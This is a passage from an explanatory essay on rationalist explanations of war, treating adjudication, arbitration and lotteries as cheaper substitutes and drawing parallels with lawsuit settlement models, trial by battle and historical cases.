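# Adjudication as a Cheaper Substitute for War Between Rational Agents

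## War and trial as the same kind of contest

In adjudication, an outside party, such as a court or a panel of arbitrators, hears a dispute and issues a decision on it. Within a country, courts handle disputes over debts, land and injuries this way. No court has the same power over disputes between countries, and governments still go to war over borders and islands. Lawyers and diplomats have long hoped that states would take such disputes to a tribunal instead, at a small fraction of the cost. Economic theory can help examine that hope, because economists' models of a lawsuit and political scientists' models of a war have nearly the same form.

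War and trial both waste resources. Litigants pay lawyers and lose months of their time, and armies destroy part of what they are fighting over. The parties could have avoided these losses by agreeing beforehand on something close to the eventual outcome. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell calls the question of why rational parties go to war instead of settling the inefficiency puzzle. Litigants mostly avoid trial. Shavell (2026), in *Settlement of Litigation May Increase or Decrease Deterrence and Social Welfare*, reports that about 90 percent of cases in US state courts, and more than 99 percent in federal courts, end without one. These are not settlement rates, because they include cases that plaintiffs drop or judges dismiss and exclude the many disputes that parties settle before anyone files a suit.

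### The bargaining range

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave the standard model, in which war is a costly lottery. Two states, A and B, dispute something they can divide, such as territory, with a total value of 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with a known probability p, and B wins all of it with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs A an amount c_A and B an amount c_B, both as shares of the prize.

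A's expected payoff from fighting is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − c_A = p − c_A, and B's is 1 − p − c_B. Suppose instead that A takes a share x and B keeps the remaining 1 − x. A prefers this division to war if x > p − c_A. B prefers it if 1 − x > 1 − p − c_B, or x < p + c_B. So both sides prefer any x between p − c_A and p + c_B to war. Fearon calls this set of divisions the bargaining range. Its width is c_A + c_B, exactly what the war would destroy.

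Suppose the prize is worth 1, A would win a war with probability p = 0.6, and war has a cost of 0.2 for each side. A then expects 0.4 from war and B expects 0.2, for a total of 0.6. Both sides do better than they would by fighting if A gets more than 0.4 and less than 0.8 of the prize. A split that follows the odds, with 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, gives each side 0.2 more than war would.

The costs here are relative to what each state hopes to gain, so a government that cares little about the territory has a high c even if it would lose few soldiers. The result needs only three other assumptions. First, A must have some true probability of winning, even if neither side knows it well. Second, leaders must not be risk-seeking, meaning that they like half the territory for certain at least as much as a coin toss for all of it. Leaders who dislike risk will accept a wider set of deals, and for them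 a range exists even if war is free. Third, the prize must be divisible. Fearon thinks most real issues are, because governments can add money or trade one issue against another, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. According to Powell, even a throne or a holy site leaves room for a deal, since the rivals could draw lots for it if they could commit to accepting the outcome.

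### The same logic in court

Economists had worked this out for courts two decades earlier. In *An Economic Analysis of the Courts* (a 1974 chapter reprinting a 1971 article), Landes starts with criminal cases, where a prosecutor and a defendant agree on a guilty plea when some sentence leaves both better off than a trial would. He then extends the argument to civil suits, with a plaintiff in place of the prosecutor and damages in place of the sentence.

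Posner (1973), in *An Economic Approach to Legal Procedure and Judicial Administration*, put the condition in its handiest form. The least a plaintiff will accept is the judgment multiplied by the plaintiff's own estimate of winning, minus the cost of litigating, plus the cost of negotiating a settlement. The most a defendant will offer is the judgment multiplied by the defendant's estimate of the plaintiff's chances, plus the cost of litigating, minus the cost of negotiating. The case goes to trial when the plaintiff's minimum is above the defendant's maximum. Write J for the stakes, q_P and q_D for the two estimates of the plaintiff's chances, C for both sides' litigation costs together and S for both sides' settlement costs together. Rearranging gives the condition for a trial:

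J × (q_P − q_D) > C − S

The parties litigate when their disagreement about the plaintiff's chances, multiplied by the stakes, exceeds what they would jointly save by settling. Suppose $100,000 is at stake, and the plaintiff's chance of winning is 80 percent in the plaintiff's estimate and 50 percent in the defendant's. The disagreement is worth $30,000. If a trial would cost the two of them $40,000 more than a settlement, they settle. If the stakes double and the extra cost of a trial stays the same, the disagreement is worth $60,000 and they go to court. Landes found some support for this in US federal district courts, where a larger share of cases went to trial when the average sentence was longer. Data from county courts were inconclusive, perhaps because the measure of sentences there was crude.

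When J is 1 and the cost of negotiating is left out, Posner's inequality becomes the condition under which disagreement eliminates the bargaining range in a war. If A puts its chance of victory at 0.9, B puts A's chance at 0.4, and each side's costs are 0.2 as before, the disagreement of 0.5 exceeds the joint cost of 0.4. A will accept no less than 0.7 and B will give up no more than 0.6, so they fight.

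The "settlement interval" in Shavell's current version of the lawsuit model is the bargaining range under another name. In one example, a victim is sure to win $100,000 at a trial that would cost the victim $60,000 and the injurer $65,000, so both prefer any settlement between $40,000 and $165,000 to a trial. This is the range from p − c_A to p + c_B with p = 1, except that a defendant can pay more than the award to avoid a trial, whereas a state cannot hand over more than the whole territory. Shavell also states a condition that the war model leaves implicit. If the trial would cost the victim more than the award, the injurer can ignore the threat to sue. A state with p = 0.1 and c_A = 0.2 is in the same position as that victim, since fighting would leave it worse off than giving way.

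Fearon saw the likeness, and remarks in a footnote that the analysis of war "runs exactly parallel" to work on pretrial bargaining. Term by term, it looks like this:

| In the model | In a lawsuit | In a war |
|---|---|---|
| Side A | Plaintiff | Challenger |
| Side B | Defendant | State that holds the prize |
| p | Chance of a judgment for the plaintiff | Chance of victory for the challenger |
| c_A, c_B | Legal fees and lost time | Deaths, destruction, military spending |
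| Result of the contest | Judgment | Military outcome |
| Deal that avoids the contest | Settlement | Peace treaty |
| Deals both sides prefer | Settlement interval | Bargaining range |
| Whoever makes the loser comply | Sheriff | Nobody |

The comparison fails in the last row. Every domestic court is backed by a sovereign strong enough to make the loser comply with a verdict. The sovereign also enforces settlements, because a litigant who signs one can sue if the other side does not pay. States have no such authority above them to enforce either verdicts or settlements. War also depends less on outside enforcement than a trial does, because a victorious army already occupies the territory, while a victorious plaintiff has only a judgment until somebody seizes the defendant's assets.

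The lack of an authority that could stop states from fighting does not by itself explain war. In 1959 Kenneth Waltz, the theorist of international politics, came close to claiming that it does, arguing that wars occur because nothing prevents them. Fearon replies that this leaves the puzzle unsolved, because the states are equally free to accept a deal inside the bargaining range, which would leave both better off than fighting.

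### Why the parties fail to settle

Private information, which is anything one side knows about its strength, its costs or its case that the other does not, can lead to war, as a small change to the example shows. A still wins with probability 0.6, but B's cost of fighting is now either 0.2 or 0.05, and only B knows which. A can demand 0.65, which B will accept in either case, or 0.8, which B will accept only if its cost is high. Demanding 0.8 brings A 0.8 if B accepts and 0.4 if B fights. If A thinks there is a three in four chance that B's cost is high, demanding 0.8 brings A 0.7 on average, more than the certain 0.65. It is therefore rational for A to demand 0.8, and one time in four there is a war.

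B cannot credibly say that its costs are low, because a B with high costs would say the same. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg", and German leaders discounted the warning. Fearon argues that ignorance alone does not explain such a war, since both sides would gain by pooling what they know. There must also be a reason to hide the truth or lie about it.

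Sometimes a side withholds information because disclosing it would reduce its advantage. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain Russia would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence and knew its own army better than Russia did, but explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely. Posner describes litigants with the same problem. A plaintiff could make the defendant less optimistic by naming a surprise witness, but would lose the surprise if settlement talks failed. Since 1938 the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure have let each side compel the other to disclose most of what it knows before trial. This requires an authority that can enforce disclosure, which states in a dispute lack.

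Economists of litigation disagree about whether they need private information to explain trials. Friedman and Wittman (2003) recall that Landes, John Gould and other pioneers assumed that the parties' expectations differed, and that later writers faulted them for lacking proper game theory. On a strict view of rationality, two people with the same information should reach the same estimate, so a lasting disagreement has to come from private information. The two accounts predict different win rates for plaintiffs as trials become rarer. According to *Reconciling Asymmetric Information and Divergent Expectations Theories of Litigation*, if trials come from chance optimism, plaintiffs should win closer to half of them. If trials come from private information, the side that knows more goes to court only when it expects to win, so the plaintiffs' win rate should drift toward 0 or 100 percent.

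A commitment problem can cause war even when neither side has secrets. A deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. Fearon's example is two gunslingers who would each rather live and let live than face a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without "an effective sheriff", neither can trust a truce. The prospect of future dealings does not help, because the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate.

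The version that matters most between states involves a shift in power. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bargaining Model of War*, a set of lecture slides, works through a two-period case, to which the numbers above can be adapted. Suppose the prize yields 1 this year and 1 next year, and a war now decides who gets both. A's chance of winning is 0.25 now and will be 0.6 next year. If B fights now, it expects 0.75 in each year, minus a single war cost of 0.2, for a total of 1.3. If B waits, A can offer it at most the whole of this year's prize, worth 1. Next year A will be strong enough to demand 0.8, leaving B with 0.2 and a total of 1.2, so B attacks now. Both sides would do better with a fixed split of 0.7 to B and 0.3 to A in each year. B would get 1.4 instead of 1.3, and A would get 0.6 instead of the 0.3 it expects from war. A would gladly promise this split now, but next year it could expect 0.4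 from fighting, so it would have no reason to keep the promise, and B knows this. If war costs the same in both years and the future is not discounted, war follows whenever A's chance of winning is going to more than double.

An advantage to striking first has a similar effect. If A wins with probability 0.85 when it attacks and 0.35 when it waits for B to attack, A will keep the peace only for a share of at least 0.65, and B will keep it only if A's share is at most 0.55. Both sides still prefer some agreements to war, but none of these is self-enforcing, because at least one side would gain by breaking it and nobody compels either side to keep it. Fearon doubts that this extreme case is common. He thinks the temptation to strike first more likely narrows the range of self-enforcing agreements and makes other obstacles harder to overcome.

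In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Private information also played a part, and in most real conflicts it is hard to separate from this kind of commitment problem. Powell argues that scholars have relied too heavily on private information to explain war. After a few years of civil war, the fighters usually know each other's strength and resolve quite well, yet they keep fighting. An outside party that could only reveal facts would therefore do little to help them.

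### Kinds of outside party

So far the report has covered negotiation, in which the two sides deal with each other directly. A mediator joins the talks but can only recommend a settlement, which either side may refuse. An arbitrator decides the matter, and in the formal models someone enforces the decision if both parties have agreed to take part. Commercial arbitration works roughly this way, because national courts will usually enforce an award. A domestic court does not need the defendant's consent. The plaintiff files a suit, and a defendant who stays away can lose by default.

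International courts are closer to arbitrators than to these domestic courts, because they generally need the consent of both states. Unlike arbitrators, they have no sovereign ready to enforce their verdicts. The word "adjudicator" covers courts and arbitrators, since both issue decisions, but not mediators.

An adjudicator that picks a winner is also running a costly lottery, but with lower costs than war. Let r be the chance that a tribunal awards the prize to A, and let k_A and k_B be each side's costs from the proceedings. Suppose r is 0.6, the same as A's chance of winning the war, and k_A and k_B are both 0.05. Then A expects 0.55 from the tribunal and B expects 0.35, and each is 0.15 better off than in a war. But if they agreed to split the prize 0.6 to 0.4 without a tribunal, each would gain a further 0.05. This leaves open what an adjudicator adds when the parties can bargain.

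## The case that only a binding promise is missing

Two states that know each other's strength do not need a tribunal to find a division that both prefer to war. But in Powell's account of war as a commitment problem, they may still fight because neither can credibly promise to honor that division. Paying for a tribunal might therefore be worthwhile if its decision bound them, since the decision would take the place of the missing promise.

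### A lottery with the odds of war

The argument is easiest to see with a prize that nobody can divide, such as a throne. In Powell's version, A wins the whole prize in a war with probability p, B wins it with probability 1 − p, and the fighting destroys a fraction d of its value, so war is worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. If the two draw lots with the same odds instead, the prize is undamaged, and the draw is worth p to A and 1 − p to B. With p = 0.6 and d = 0.4, war is worth 0.36 to A and 0.24 to B, while the draw is worth 0.6 and 0.4.

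Powell calls the draw "the equivalent costless lottery", and one exists for any war. As long as both sides know the odds, even a war with several campaigns, offers and truces amounts to a chance that A ends up with the prize, a chance that B does, and some expected destruction. A lottery with the same two chances and no destruction is better for both sides.

The lottery works even for leaders who like to gamble, a case in which Fearon's bargaining range can disappear. Suppose each side values a share of the prize at the square of its size, so that half the territory is worth a quarter as much as the whole. If A would win a war with probability p = 0.6 and war costs each side 0.2, war is worth 0.4 to A and 0.2 to B. To match that, A would need a certain share of about 0.63 and B about 0.45. Those shares add up to more than the whole, so no division satisfies both. A lottery that gives A the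 whole prize with probability 0.6 and B the whole prize with probability 0.4 is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, so both prefer it to war.

Fearon accepted that an indivisible prize could in principle explain a war, and later scholars applied the idea to sacred places and ethnic homelands. Powell replies that these disputes have a solution, but the rivals cannot commit to it. That leaves two rational explanations of war, private information and commitment problems. In *Stall Wars*, Spaniel, Bils and Judd (2020) similarly argue that a weighted coin flip would settle a dispute over an indivisible prize, but that nobody can believe the loser's promise to honor the result.

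Powell compares the lottery to arbitration. Two firms that disagree about a contract will prefer binding arbitration to an expensive lawsuit if their chances of winning are roughly the same in both. But if the loser can ignore the award or go to court anyway, Powell writes, "arbitration has little to offer". Firms can rely on national courts to make arbitration binding, but Powell does not say who would do this for two governments.

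### Before the verdict and after it

How close do the chances have to be? Suppose a tribunal awards the whole prize to A with probability r, and the proceedings cost the two sides k_A and k_B. A prefers the tribunal to war if r − k_A > p − c_A. B prefers it if 1 − r − k_B > 1 − p − c_B. Both therefore accept if

p − c_A + k_A < r < p + c_B − k_B

If p = 0.6, war costs each side 0.2, and a tribunal costs each side 0.02, both sides accept any r between 0.42 and 0.78. At r = 0.6, A gets 0.58 from the tribunal and 0.4 from war, while B gets 0.38 from the tribunal and 0.2 from war.

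Both sides would accept a tribunal if r, A's chance of winning there, falls within the bargaining range after each side's limit is tightened by its own tribunal costs. Such an r exists whenever the tribunal costs the two sides less in total than the war would. It only has to roughly match A's chance of winning the war, so the judges are free to decide by law. A would accept a court that gave it only a 45 percent chance rather than fight a war it would probably win.

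A strong state with a weak legal case may refuse adjudication. If p is 0.9, A refuses any tribunal that gives it less than a 72 percent chance of winning. The eighteenth-century Genevan jurist Jean-Jacques Burlamaqui considered the weaker side's position in *Of those things, which ought to precede war*. He argues that a sovereign should not normally leave the safety of the state to a drawing of lots, but that a ruler too weak to resist an unjust attack may reasonably do so, exchanging certain ruin for an uncertain danger. But an attacker that strong has no reason to agree.

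In the example, both sides prefer a fair coin with no tribunal costs to war only if A's chance of winning the war is between 0.3 and 0.7. Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields tested a similar choice in *Resolving Conflict by a Random Device*, which appeared in a journal as *Parity Promotes Peace* (2014). Two players can first agree to flip a coin for an indivisible prize. Otherwise, they compete for it by spending resources on a contest. In theory, players of similar strength should flip the coin, and a much stronger player should insist on fighting. In the experiment, the coin prevented some, but not all, of the conflicts between players of similar strength.

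Disagreement about the odds of winning a war can also leave no tribunal that both sides would accept. In the earlier example, where A put its chance of victory at 0.9 and B put it at 0.4, A would want r above 0.72 and B would want it below 0.58. No r satisfies both, so they would not go to court even if its award were perfectly enforced.

The harder test is whether the loser complies with the verdict. The legal costs are already spent, so the loser compares what it has with what it could get by fighting. If A loses, it has nothing and war is still worth 0.4 to it, so it complies only if defiance carries a penalty of at least 0.4, beyond the losses of the war itself. If B loses, war is still worth 0.2 to it, so the penalty must be at least 0.2. A needs the larger penalty because it has the better army. The penalty might come from other governments or, between software agents, from code that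 carries out the award without the loser's consent.

A penalty that restrains only one side is not enough. Suppose B would obey a verdict against it and A would not. If they go to the tribunal, A gets the whole prize if it wins and fights if it loses, which is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.02 = 0.74. B gets nothing if it loses and a war if it wins, which is worth 0.4 × 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.06. B never agrees to the tribunal, because fighting at the start is worth 0.2. If neither side would obey, the tribunal only adds its costs to those of the war.

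If A loses the verdict, it may be able to win part of the prize just by threatening war. B can expect 0.2 from a war but keeps 0.6 if it gives A the 0.4 that A could expect from fighting, so B would rather give way. An unenforced verdict that awards the whole prize to one side therefore tends to reopen the bargaining it was supposed to end.

A tribunal can avoid all this by dividing the prize. If it gives A any share between 0.4 and 0.8, neither side gains by fighting, and the award needs no enforcement. An even split, for example, gives A 0.5 where war offers 0.4, and B 0.5 where war offers 0.2. But the parties could have agreed on any of these divisions without a tribunal and saved themselves 0.04 in costs, and an award outside that range needs somebody to enforce it. Anyone who thinks that tribunals prevent wars therefore has to explain what a tribunal adds. It might tell the parties something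 they did not know, single out one division among the many they would accept, or bring in outsiders who punish a loser for defying the award.

A tribunal without enforcement can settle a dispute over small stakes, but such a dispute is unlikely to lead to war anyway. If the prize is a third as large and the costs of war are unchanged, c_A and c_B rise from 0.2 to 0.6. War is then worth nothing to A and less than nothing to B, so both would obey an unfavorable verdict. For the same reason, neither would have gained by fighting over so small a prize even without a tribunal.

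### When the parties could not have agreed unaided

The dilemma assumes that the balance of power stays fixed. If it is about to shift, the parties may be unable to reach any division that both will keep, and a binding award would provide the commitment they lack.

Powell traces several kinds of war to one condition. War follows when a change in what one side could get by fighting is larger than everything the two sides would save by staying at peace. For patient states the condition reduces to Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in one side's chance of victory and d is again the fraction of the prize that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the prize and one state's chance of victory is about to rise by more than 25 percentage points, its rival will attack before the rise happens. The same inequality applies to a first-strike advantage, with Δ as the gap between A's chance of victory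 if it attacks first and its chance if it waits. A state that chooses to talk lets its rival strike first, so negotiating itself shifts power toward the rival.

Land can also be a source of military strength, as the Golan Heights were in the Six Day War of 1967. Powell discusses a model by Fearon in which each concession makes the next demand harder to resist. If the probability of victory changes smoothly as land changes hands, the stronger side takes the land slice by slice and no war occurs. War requires a sudden jump in that probability, as when a concession includes a mountain pass. If war destroys a fixed fraction d of the prize, the jump must be at least d/(1 − d), which is again 25 percentage points when war destroys a fifth. Powell thinks jumps of that size are less plausible than small ones.

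In the earlier example of a rising state, both sides preferred a fixed split of 0.3 to A and 0.7 to B in each of two years. The parties can name that split themselves, so a tribunal helps only if it can hold A to the split in the second year, when A could get more by fighting.

Spaniel and colleagues describe a commitment problem that can arise without a shift in power. The Tamil Tigers, who rebelled in Sri Lanka in 1983, lost after a quarter of a century, but at their height they ran courts and a bank in the territory they held, and they could benefit from that territory while the fighting lasted. Suppose a government has a 0.8 chance of winning in the end, rebels hold 0.8 of the territory during the war, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.2 while it continues. The government is patient and puts 90 percent of its weight on the period after the war, while the rebels put only 30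 percent there.

War is worth 0.1 × (0.2 − 0.2) + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 to the government and 0.7 × (0.8 − 0.2) + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48 to the rebels. These add up to 1.2, so no permanent split of a territory worth 1 can satisfy both. Both would do better than war under a deal that lets the rebels keep 0.8 for as long as the war would have lasted and then requires them to hand over all but 0.2. That deal is worth 0.74 to the government and 0.62 to the rebels. But when the handover came due, the rebels would fight, because war would be worth 0.48 to them and complying only 0.2. The government can foresee this, so it rejects the deal. If both sides were equally patient, or the war ended at once, they could always find a settlement.

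Here a tribunal would prevent a war that the parties could not prevent by bargaining, but only if it had the power to enforce a handover date.

### Why victory needs no sheriff

A victorious army takes the prize and also weakens the side that might try to take it back. Powell describes fighting as a way to "lock in" a share. In the simplest models, the war ends with one state eliminated, so that state cannot fight again. A loser that survives has usually lost the troops, weapons or ground it would need to try again. Suppose A loses the war and would have only a 0.1 chance of winning a second one. With the same costs, another war is worth −0.1 to A, so it accepts defeat. If A loses in court instead, its army is as strong as before, so its chance of victory is still 0.6 and war is still worth 0.4.

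Victory may also save the winner the cost of guarding the prize. Many models of war leave out what states must spend on weapons and soldiers to deter an attack. Powell shows that a state may prefer to fight if deterring a rival forever would cost more than trying to remove it. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or into a kind of dictatorship.

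A tribunal's lottery with the odds of war may therefore be worth less than it seems. Suppose each side must keep paying an amount g for defense after a verdict, whereas a war to the finish would end that expense. Even a free lottery at 0.6 to 0.4 is then worth only 0.6 − g to A and 0.4 − g to B. If g is more than 0.2, both sides would rather fight. A verdict that disarmed the loser would solve this problem but would be even harder to enforce.

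Military settlements also fail when the loser recovers. France lost Alsace and Lorraine to Germany in 1871, refused to accept the loss as legitimate, and regained both in 1918 with the help of allies. Most wars end well short of eliminating either side, and a defeated state that keeps its population and tax revenue can rebuild its army. Still, war gives the winner an advantage until the loser recovers, while a verdict doesn't weaken the loser at all.

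### Lots, champions and battles

People have often agreed to replace a larger fight with a less destructive contest, so we can check the argument against some evidence. According to a study that Fearon cites, Mafia families have avoided wars among themselves by drawing lots for construction contracts. A family that loses a draw gives up one contract and can presumably hope to win a later one, so the loss is hardly worth a war.

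States have seldom done anything similar with thrones or provinces. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a dispute over which prince would become king of Spain. Fearon doubts that anyone thought of letting the two candidates take turns. The idea would have broken so many conventions that no government could have defended it at home. Rulers in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries traded land more freely than later rulers did, and Fearon attributes part of the change to nationalism.

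Hugo Grotius, the Dutch jurist whose 1625 treatise helped to found international law, lists conference, arbitration and the lot in the chapter *On Doubtful Causes* as ways for nations to settle disputed rights without war. He treats single combat as closely related to the lot. Another chapter, *On the good faith of states, by which war is ended*, covers lots, agreed combat and arbitration together, and its title implies that good faith has to hold the loser to the result. Grotius also wanted congresses of Christian rulers that would compel stubborn parties to accept fair terms, which suggests he had some doubt that good faith would be enough.

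The famous single combats are mostly legends, and even in the legends the losers often fail to keep their word. In the *Iliad*, the Greeks and Trojans agree that a duel between Menelaus and Paris will decide the war. A goddess rescues Paris when he is losing, a Trojan archer breaks the truce, and the war goes on. Livy tells how Rome and Alba Longa let three brothers from each side, the Horatii and the Curiatii, fight to decide which city would rule the other. Alba lost and submitted, but its leader soon betrayed Rome in another war, and the Romans destroyed the city.

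Burlamaqui gives the best argument against staking a state on such a fight. A country that loses one or two battles can fight on and may win the third, but a country that has agreed to abide by one combat gives up those chances. He would still allow the combat if the war offered no prospect of a good end. His objection also shows why the promise is hard to believe, since the loser still has its army and all the chances it agreed to give up.

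Medieval England had a version that worked: from the Norman Conquest to 1179, trial by battle was the main way of deciding who owned disputed land. The claimant asked the king for an order bringing the holder of the land to court. If the evidence did not settle the matter, a champion for each side fought before the judges and a crowd. According to the Lincoln Record Society's *Trial by Battle* (1920), the holder could choose battle over the verdict of his neighbours. A champion lost if he died or cried "craven", and if both were still standing when the stars came out, the holder kept the land.

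The official reason for deciding land disputes by combat was that God would favor the rightful owner. Leeson (2011), in *Trial by Battle*, gives an economic one. Feudal rules made land hard to sell, since a sale could require the consent of lords and heirs, so it mattered that the court gave the land to whoever valued it more. Combat tended to do this because both sides hired professional champions, the better champions charged more, and the side that valued the land more would pay more. In the thirteenth century, Henry of Fernberg contracted for £20, while John of Smerill agreed to £8, payable only if he won.

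In Leeson's model, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spent on champions. Suppose the land is worth £60 to the claimant and £40 to the holder. The claimant spends £14.40, the holder spends £9.60, and the claimant wins 60 percent of the time. Together they spend £24. In an ordinary auction, the claimant would pay about £40 to outbid the holder. Leeson has no figures for total spending on champions, but because people rarely kept champions on permanent retainer, he infers that they did not live in fear of fraudulent claims.

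In a trial by battle over land, the court forced the loser to give up the land. After the fight, the king ordered the sheriff to give the winner possession, and the judges publicly announced the winner's title. The losing champion paid a £3 fine for perjury and could never again be a witness in someone else's case. Trial by battle thus shows that people will accept a verdict decided by hired fighters when a sovereign enforces it. Leeson distinguishes these trials from combats between champions of two armies, which were a diplomatic device for making war cheaper and had no sheriff to enforce the result.

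In *The Verdict of Battle*, the Yale legal historian James Whitman makes the bolder claim that war once worked as a trial. The publisher's summary in Legal History Blog's *New Release* (2012) describes the eighteenth-century pitched battle as a legal proceeding in which both sides agreed to accept the result. The winner took the spoils, sometimes including a kingdom, and the killing largely stayed on the battlefield. The American Conservative's *The Verdict of Battle*, a post about the book, reprints a passage in which Whitman says that lawyers of the time saw battle as a "tacit contract of chance". His main example is Silesia, which Frederick the Great of Prussia took from Austria in the 1740s. Whitman says that even the Austrian ruler, Maria Theresa, accepted the conquest as legitimate after Frederick's victories at Mollwitz and Chotusitz.

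If Whitman is right, losers accepted the result of a costly lottery with no one to enforce it, which the compliance condition makes unlikely when the prize is large. This may be partly because the prizes were limited. A king who had lost one province still had his throne, and he could lose several more provinces by fighting on. Whitman thinks these limits disappeared once wars became contests over forms of government. In a passage in *The Verdict of Battle and the "Right Side" of History*, another post from The American Conservative, he writes that modern victors "claim limitless rights". A loser who faces unlimited demands has less to gain by stopping.

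The historian David Bell, reviewing the book in The New Republic, doubts that losers usually respected the verdict of battle. For some sixty years, France supported the heirs of James II, who lost the English throne in 1688. Colonial wars and most civil wars never followed the pattern. After Waterloo, the allies treated Napoleon as an outlaw and exiled him instead of letting him concede and keep his crown. Bell also suggests that German rulers were unusually inclined to treat their quarrels as legal ones because they all belonged to the Holy Roman Empire. Aristocratic manners, he suggests, may explain the restraint of eighteenth-century war better than law does. He concludes that the law of victory was mainly an ideal, which rulers sometimes lived up to.

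Even Silesia is weaker evidence than Whitman makes it. Maria Theresa spent the years after her defeat building an alliance to recover the province, and Frederick nearly lost everything in the Seven Years' War of 1756 to 1763. He survived because an admirer came to the Russian throne. Austria had kept to the verdict only while it was too weak to challenge it, as the model predicts.

Laboratory subjects comply with non-binding settlements more often than the model predicts. In *Commitment problems in conflict resolution*, Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues (2015) gave groups a non-binding way to settle a conflict, so dissatisfied players could still fight. Many players kept to the result anyway. Groups that had chosen to use the procedure kept to it more reliably, but only when they had paid to use it. Paying may commit people to the procedure, or the people willing to pay may be those who already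 meant to comply. There was also more conflict overall when groups had to pay to use the procedure than when it was free or compulsory. Governments that pay to go to court may resemble the groups that paid to opt in, but laboratory players give up far less by keeping their word than a state does when it surrenders a province.

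## The case that a third party reveals information more cheaply than fighting

A binding promise does not help rivals who disagree about who would win. In the earlier example, A put its chance of victory at 0.9 and B put it at 0.4, and no tribunal could offer odds that suited both. They can agree only after at least one changes its estimate. A war eventually changes such estimates, but at great cost, so it would be worth paying an outsider who could change them beforehand.

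### What the sides learn by fighting

The historian Geoffrey Blainey blamed war on disagreement over which state is stronger, and held that fighting stops once the rivals agree on their relative strength. Wagner (2000), in *Bargaining and War*, observes that nearly all wars end because the two sides agree to stop while both could still fight, and concludes that fighting is part of the bargaining. Models that treat war as a single choice at the outset, such as the costly lottery, leave out how the sides come to agree.

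Slantchev's *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (2003) models a war in which two states fight one battle at a time over a fixed number of military objectives and make each other offers between battles. One state, B, knows how likely each side is to win a battle. The other, A, has to infer this from B's offers and the results of the battles.

Battles give A evidence of B's strength because a weak B can make the same demands as a strong one but cannot keep winning as often. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be strong or weak, and A would win 70 percent of its battles against a weak B but only 40 percent against a strong one. If A loses a battle, the chance that B is weak falls from one half to one third, because a weak B wins 30 percent of the time and a strong B wins 60 percent. After three straight defeats, it is one in nine.

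Luck decides many battles, so their results are a rough guide to each side's strength. Slantchev finds that A learns more from how B negotiates, even though B can bluff. Rejecting a reasonable offer means fighting another battle, which a weak B is less willing to do. The two settle once they roughly agree on how likely each outcome is, so a state can make peace without believing that it would have lost.

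In Slantchev's original solution, a weak B accepts A's first offer, a moderately strong B makes an acceptable counteroffer after one battle, and a very strong B settles after two. In a correction with the same title, Slantchev (2006) withdrew the proof. A patient, moderately strong B may prefer to imitate a very strong B for another round, so both types can keep fighting until A's next offer separates them.

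The sides could save lives by telling each other the truth at the start, but often they will not even talk. In more than half of the wars since the Second World War, at least one side refused to talk throughout, in public or in private (Mastro and Siegel 2023). One reason is that the enemy may take willingness to talk as a sign of weakness. *Fighting rather than Bargaining* (Fearon 2007) describes a government that makes offers to rebels but cannot commit to keeping them. If the rebels accept, they reveal their weakness, and the government can then offer less. Weak rebels therefore have reason to keep fighting, and the war can go on for long periods without a serious offer from either side.

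Admitting weakness to an enemy is expensive. It might cost less to admit it to an outsider who can keep a secret.

### What a verdict could tell them

Courts do give litigants information. *Conflict and the Social Contract* (Bester and Wärneryd, 2006) uses one set of equations for both lawsuits and wars. Each side has a level of strength that only it knows and that affects its chance of winning. Strength means weapons in a war and, in a lawsuit, the merits of the case, the hours lawyers have spent on it, or both.

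A judge who comments on the merits before trial tells litigants about their chances in court, which is what they disagree on. States that would otherwise go to war disagree about their chances on the battlefield, and a judge's view of an old treaty or map may have no bearing on those chances.

In the earlier example, A does not know whether war would cost B 0.2 or 0.05. If a tribunal examines the documents and finds that the island belongs to B, A still learns nothing about B's costs. Unless someone enforces the verdict, A makes the same risky demand as before, and war still breaks out one time in four.

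A verdict might affect military strength if soldiers fight harder for a claim that a court has upheld, or if other governments send the winner weapons. But then the verdict changes the balance of power instead of revealing it.

Agreeing to go to court can also reveal information. With war costs of 0.2 and tribunal costs of 0.02, A accepts a tribunal with even odds only if its chance of winning a war is below 0.68, so B learns from A's agreement that A is not an overwhelming favorite. A government that wants to look strong may refuse for that reason alone, much as it may refuse peace talks.

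Some outsiders know things that the rivals do not. In 1990, when India and Pakistan were close to war, the American official Robert Gates met the leaders of both countries and shared US intelligence and the results of war games to show that neither side would gain by fighting. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, use this mission as their example of a mediator with independent knowledge. They also quote the political scientist Kyle Beardsley, who doubts that many intermediaries have better intelligence than the combatants and are willing to share it. Judges have no intelligence services and run no war games, so an outsider usually has to get its information from the parties.

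### The most an arbitrator can achieve

Bester and Wärneryd worked out how much an outsider can achieve by asking each side how strong it is, then either imposing a division or letting them fight. In the formal models, this outsider is an arbitrator whose decisions bind only parties that have agreed to take part.

Suppose two sides can fight over a prize worth 1, and war destroys a fifth of it. Each side is either strong or weak and knows only its own type, but both know that each has a 0.7 chance of being strong. If they fight, a strong side takes the remaining 0.8 from a weak one, while two sides of equal strength can each expect 0.4.

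A strong side then expects 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52 from war. Two strong sides together expect 1.04, which is more than the whole prize, so no fixed division can satisfy both. Each would get only 0.4 if they fought, but expects more because the other side might be weak.

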